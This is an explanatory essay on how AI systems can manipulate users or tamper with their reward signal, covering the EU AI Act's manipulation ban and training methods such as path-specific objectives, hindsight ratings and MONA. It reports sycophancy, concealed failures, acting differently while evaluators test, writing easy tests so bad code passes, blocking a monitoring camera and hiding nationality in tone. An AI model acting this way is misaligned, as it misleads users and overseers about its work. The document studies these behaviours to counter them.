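Manipulation wrongs the person it influences, while reward tampering corrupts the measurement. The two are easy to confuse because the usual definition of feedback tampering combines them. Carroll and colleagues quote Everitt and colleagues, who describe an agent that manipulates the user into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward without benefiting the user. By that definition, feedback tampering always involves manipulation, but reward tampering more broadly need not.

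Suppose a railway line's program decides when to offer callers the satisfaction questionnaire, and learns to offer it only after smooth calls. Its average rating rises as a result. This is reward tampering if the designers assumed the questionnaire would reach a fair sample of callers. But nobody has been manipulated, because every caller gets the same service as before and those who answer do so honestly. An honest warning that lowers callers' standards is a less clear case of reward tampering without manipulation.

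A system can also manipulate people without tampering with its reward. In one of Susser and colleagues' examples, the ride company Uber showed its drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand, which encouraged them to drive for highly uncertain rewards. Susser and colleagues consider this clearly manipulative. People at Uber designed those maps, but suppose a program rewarded for keeping drivers on the road had learned to draw them. The program would have wronged the drivers, but its reward would be accurate, because they really would have worked the extra hours and the company wanted them to.

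Flattery and hiding a failed booking can each be both manipulation and reward tampering. Priming callers to say "leave" is normally neither, because any gain in the rating reflects a call that went better. But if regular callers have learned which words to use over a year of calling the line, their ratings correctly show how well it serves them but overstate how well it would serve a newcomer. Whether this makes the score wrong depends on which of these the company wanted to measure.

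A company is also more likely to notice reward tampering than manipulation, because a corrupted score leads it to keep worse versions of its system, which gives it a reason to look for tampering. It has much less reason to look for manipulation that helps it meet an accurately measured target, so laws are more necessary against that kind of manipulation than against reward tampering.

### Where European law draws the line

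The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a). According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
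- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission published its guidelines two days later. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 left the ban on manipulation in place. It also added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future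 of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

In the first draft of the EU AI Act, the ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones. This brought the law closer to the trickery and pressure accounts of manipulation. The European Commission says that manipulative techniques are typically covert, but that the ban also covers influences people know about and still can't control or resist. An account based only on hidden influence would exclude these.

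The law is also broader than Susser and colleagues' definition on intent. Although the ban includes the word "purposefully", the European Commission applies it to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. Its example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on people's judgements. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism with simulated users. The Commission's guidelines exempt incidental manipulation, provided that the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Someone still has to decide when learned behaviour stops being incidental, as with Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent.

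Consent can make a hidden technique acceptable. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques but isn't manipulative, because it does so openly and with the user's free and informed agreement. In this example, the Commission gives more weight to whether the user accepts the influence than to whether it bypasses their reasoning.

Most of the six cases fall outside the ban because it requires significant harm. Priming, narrow questions and honest warnings would be very unlikely to cause such harm. Ordinary flattery probably wouldn't either, since the guidelines exclude a companion app that keeps users engaged by acting like a human but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Concealing a failed booking looks like a deceptive technique that changes a decision, but a lost weekend in New York would rarely count as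 significant harm. Other EU law may still apply. Consumer law, for example, forbids misleading commercial practices that lead people into transactions they would not otherwise have made, and a traveller misled by a travel company might have a better claim under it.

The therapy chatbots that encouraged drug use, by contrast, resemble a European Commission example in which a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them into dangerous exercise. That chatbot would fall under the ban even if the company hadn't intended this. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but the guidelines allow them to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is tailored to them, which matters for a model that harms only 2% of its users. The ban doesn't cover research before a product's release, so Williams and colleagues' experiment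 with simulated users would have been lawful. This exemption doesn't apply to tests on real people in real conditions.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly, partly because the penalties are severe.

The law does little to regulate whether a company's measurements are accurate. The program that offers its questionnaire only after smooth calls doesn't distort anyone's behaviour, so it meets none of the conditions that concern users. The guidelines' closest example to reward tampering is a system that recognises when evaluators are testing it and stops behaving badly until they finish. The guidelines treat this as deception, and the ban may apply if the behaviour is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

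Developers can set a lower threshold than significant harm in their own rules. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged flattery whether or not it caused such harm, so the GPT-4o update went against them by telling users what they wanted to hear. But such a rule can't stop a release if no required test checks for the behavior, and none did in that case.

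## Training methods that reduce the gain from influencing the rater

A release test can catch flattery only after a model has learned it, but developers can also change the training so that influencing the rater brings less reward. The filters in Williams and colleagues' experiment removed some of the rated conversations without changing users' ratings. Other methods change which of a system's effects on the rating it is rewarded for, who gives the rating and when, or how much credit the system gets for later ratings.

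### Counting only some of the effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The paper's method trains the agent so that changing people's beliefs earns it no reward, which means designers don't have to define the right beliefs.

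For a telephone service, the delicate state could be the standards by which callers judge it. An opening prompt can affect the rating in several ways:

- prompt → caller's words → service → rating
- prompt → caller's standards → rating
- prompt → caller's words → service → caller's standards → rating

The last of these occurs when callers get used to good service and start to expect it. Real questionnaires mix these effects. Walker's survey for ELVIS covered the pace of the conversation, which depends mostly on the service, and how ELVIS compared with a similar interface, which depends partly on what callers think of the alternative.

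A path-specific objective keeps the effect that runs through the caller's words and the service, and removes any effect that passes through the caller's standards. It gives each opening a the score

score(a) = R(S(a), Z(ā))

Here S(a) is the service that follows opening a, ā is a default opening, and Z(ā) denotes the standards the caller would have had after the default. R is the rating that a caller with those standards would give S(a).

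In this invented example, the rating is 4 plus the quality of the service minus the caller's standards:

| Opening | Service | Caller's standards | Actual rating | Path-specific score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain (the default) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Suggests wording that the recogniser handles well | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Describes how bad other services are | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
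| Does both | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

A program trained on actual ratings would learn to disparage other services rather than suggest wording. The path-specific score reverses this because it measures every opening by the standards of a caller who heard the plain one. Suggesting wording then scores 4 + 5.6 − 5.0 = 4.6, so useful speech shaping keeps its full reward even though it makes callers more demanding.

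But doing both also scores 4.6, so leaving out the talk about other services wouldn't raise the program's score. The method removes the gain from influencing callers' standards but doesn't penalize it. If the talk made the service even slightly slower, the program would drop it.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into a river, which earns it a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long route and earns 1. When the researchers made a tenth of the path-specific agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short route. Similarly, a phone service trained this way could adapt to a caller who happened to have low standards, but it would gain nothing by lowering a caller's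 standards.

### What designers would have to know

A company can't get the last column of the table from its ratings, because no caller gets the service from one opening while holding the standards that another would have produced. Experiments with different openings generally can't reveal the score either, because it should count only the direct effect of service on the rating, and service also affects the rating through the caller's standards. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can calculate such scores in a simulator or with extra assumptions. Designers also need a correct causal diagram and some way to observe the delicate state.

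Designers must also decide what to treat as delicate. If they protect only the user's standards, the model is still rewarded for talking a user out of going to New York, because this changes what the user asks for. They would have to protect the user's goals as well. A false belief that a booking went through is harder to deal with. Good service normally raises the rating because the user believes it was good, so holding that belief fixed would also remove the reward for making the booking.

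An agent with nothing to gain from influencing users can still do so as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate but allowing the agent to influence their loyalty. Interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because even random recommendations changed them in this simulation. The method makes an agent safe only if actions that aren't aimed at the delicate state rarely harm it.

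A tutoring program would learn nothing useful from this objective if its designers declared the student's knowledge delicate. The framework handles this by openly rewarding improvements in skills and reserving the protection for things like political views. That works for a caller's vocabulary in a phone system, but not when a lesson changes a skill and an outlook together.

### Penalising changes in the user

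In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. They train a neural network to infer a user's preferences from logs of which items the user was offered and which they chose, and check the inferred preferences by how well these predict the user's next choice. To test a new recommender, they let it offer items to a simulated user, draw a likely choice, add that to the history and repeat.

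They then compare the predicted preferences with two alternatives they consider safe. In the first, the user's preferences never change. In the second, which they call natural preference shifts, the user's preferences develop as they would have with a recommender that picked items at random. During training, the recommender earns reward for items that suit the user's current preferences, and equal reward for items that would have suited the user under each alternative.

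The results come from simulated users, who started with similar tastes and became more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions. The table shows how well each recommender's items suited the users.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Ordinary, next step only | Ordinary, long-term | Penalised, long-term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
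| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scored highest on users' current preferences because it had moved them towards tastes that were easy to satisfy. Judged by users' initial preferences, its items scored slightly below zero. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30%. The total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised system was trained to raise that total, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. The penalised recommender's items also suited users' original tastes better than their current ones, which may serve users poorly if they have changed their minds.

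These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company could observe. Using the network's estimates of those preferences overstated the total for the ordinary recommender, the more manipulative of the two, as 8.91 instead of 6.33. The penalised recommender still ranked higher.

The designers choose the baseline. The researchers' ideal is a user who knows about all the available content and has full control over how their preferences develop. Random recommendations are only a practical substitute. A phone company could compare callers' standards with those of people who had heard randomly chosen prompts. But if some of those prompts criticized other services, the standards of the people in the baseline group would already be lowered.

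### Whether a penalty would forbid teaching

This kind of penalty could discourage a lesson that made callers more demanding, because the lesson would move their standards away from the baseline. The defence is that the list of safe changes is deliberately incomplete. A large departure from the list is a signal for designers to investigate, and they can add the change if it turns out to be harmless.

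In their later paper, which uses the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues suggest a rule that allows some influence. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could produce would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among acceptable policies, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

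The two tactics earned identical ratings on the invented bus line described earlier, but this rule distinguishes them. Doing nothing earns 40 points over ten calls. By the caller's original standards, the lesson earns 3 + 9 × 4.5 = 43.5. Talking about bad telephone services earns 3 + 9 × 4 = 39 because it doesn't improve the later calls, so the rule forbids it. The rule allows the lesson if it doesn't change the caller's standards, or if a more demanding caller would also prefer it to doing nothing.

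Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be far too cautious. Bob's two selves disagree so completely that the rule permits only doing nothing. Diana's case has the same numbers, so under the rule her trainer could never encourage her to exercise.

### Ratings from outside the conversation

A simpler method is to have someone other than the user rate the system. Researchers working with the Pittsburgh bus line had several experts rate the quality of each exchange and used the median, which they called Interaction Quality. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ratings that users gave turn by turn in the laboratory. The researchers considered this close enough to use the expert score in place of user satisfaction. But a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in users' rankings unexplained,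 and we can't tell from it whether the system had charmed the users or the experts had missed something.

*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) trained a program to predict such expert ratings from conversations about buses, then used its predictions as the reward for training dialogue systems in five other domains. These systems did well on both task success and user satisfaction.

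Expert ratings can still reward speech shaping, since an expert can see that an exchange went more smoothly after a better prompt. But a tedious lesson might lose points if the expert scores each exchange without knowing that the caller will ring again. This reward also contained no information about the task, so a wrong train time delivered promptly and without misunderstandings could get a good score.

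A system can also learn undesirable behaviour from an outside rater's mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an evaluator who can't observe the truth and rewards answers according to an honest best guess. It proves that if the evaluator's errors follow a learnable pattern, a robustly capable agent is guaranteed to generalise in undesirable ways. In the telephone case, experts who always believed a confident confirmation would reward it even when it was false. Changing the rater protects against influence on the caller's mood, but it doesn't help when the same behaviour would mislead both the caller and the expert.

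### Rating after the outcome is known

Callers could also give their own ratings later, once they know whether the train was there. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this idea. They argue that people who rate advice straight away have to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice can distort this prediction, which lets a chatbot earn reward by making people too optimistic.

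Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulate them. In their main task, a chatbot advises a customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the product details. A language model playing the customer decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then judges the advice. The researchers can keep the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said, so overselling a television doesn't improve that outcome.

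The researchers tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. One had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings with hindsight. Participants received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

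| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The measure of benefit gives −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would therefore have done better on average to buy nothing, but their first ratings didn't reflect this. For the hindsight version, first ratings correlated with actual benefit.

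This is the best evidence here that changing the feedback can help real people, although language models supplied the training feedback and the requirements weren't the participants' own. Hindsight also would not have protected Bob, and a requirement such as 8K resolution is unusually easy to check, unlike advice about a quarrel.

Participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. The chatbot that discourages a traveller from booking could therefore score well under the same procedure. The evaluator would need to see what would have happened if the traveller had gone to catch this.

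Speech shaping does well when rated in hindsight, because a caller who was steered towards the word "leave" and caught the right bus has no reason to lower the rating. Teaching can also do well if the evaluator sees far enough ahead to notice the results. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of longer, more complicated processes.

### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

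Some influence pays off only over many conversations. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove this gain by training an agent on one step at a time, a method they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent gets no credit for later rewards, so an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful, which lets the agent act sensibly over longer periods. The overseer has to judge each action without seeing how it turns out.

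On the invented bus line, the lesson and the talk about bad services both lower the first rating from 4 to 3. A program that maximizes only the current call's rating would choose neither, so a short horizon alone would rule out teaching as well. Suppose an overseer predicts that the lesson will improve each of the next nine calls by half a point, and adds 4.5 points to its score. The lesson then scores 7.5, while the plain opening still scores 4 and the talk 3. This works only if the overseer predicts how much the service will improve, because an overseer who predicted higher ratings would give the talk the same bonus.

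In one of the paper's experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so poor code earned high reward. The one-step version earned less reward but wrote code that did better on proper tests.

In another experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could score twice by blocking the camera that watched the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the released data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and the agent with ideal approval in none. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned imitation, which is closer to what a company would have. The best version never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.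 The agents with learned approval had at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with around a million in the original, and mostly failed at everything, so the absence of cheating is little evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Why flattery survives

A compliment just before the questionnaire raises the current rating, so even a program that ignores every later call gains from giving one. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't solve sycophancy because of this immediate gain. They also prove that the agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval it receives for its current action, for example by making a useless step look promising. An overseer outside the conversation is harder to charm than the caller, but the agent can still mislead them.

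They reply that harm done in one step is usually easier to spot than a plan spread over many. They advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and to use other methods to counter flattery. Most speech shaping would still occur, because a question and its answer fit into one step and the system is rewarded immediately when it recognises the answer better.

The method can keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss and don't recommend the method for present systems, whose mistakes developers can usually still detect and correct. They intend it for systems whose plans people can't understand.

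One-step training also conflicts with hindsight feedback. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on the loan. They built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically if the applicant was English than if they were Welsh. One-step training stopped this, but the hints came back when the approval was based on letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result, because they helped the copy score well.

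Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good in advance. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, however, advice that seemed good in advance left people worse off. Whether to judge in advance or in hindsight depends on how far designers trust their measure of the outcome. In the loan experiment, the score rewarded the use of nationality, so showing the outcome encouraged what the designers wanted to prevent. The case for hindsight is stronger when the measure is whether a caller got the right train time, which is much harder to game.
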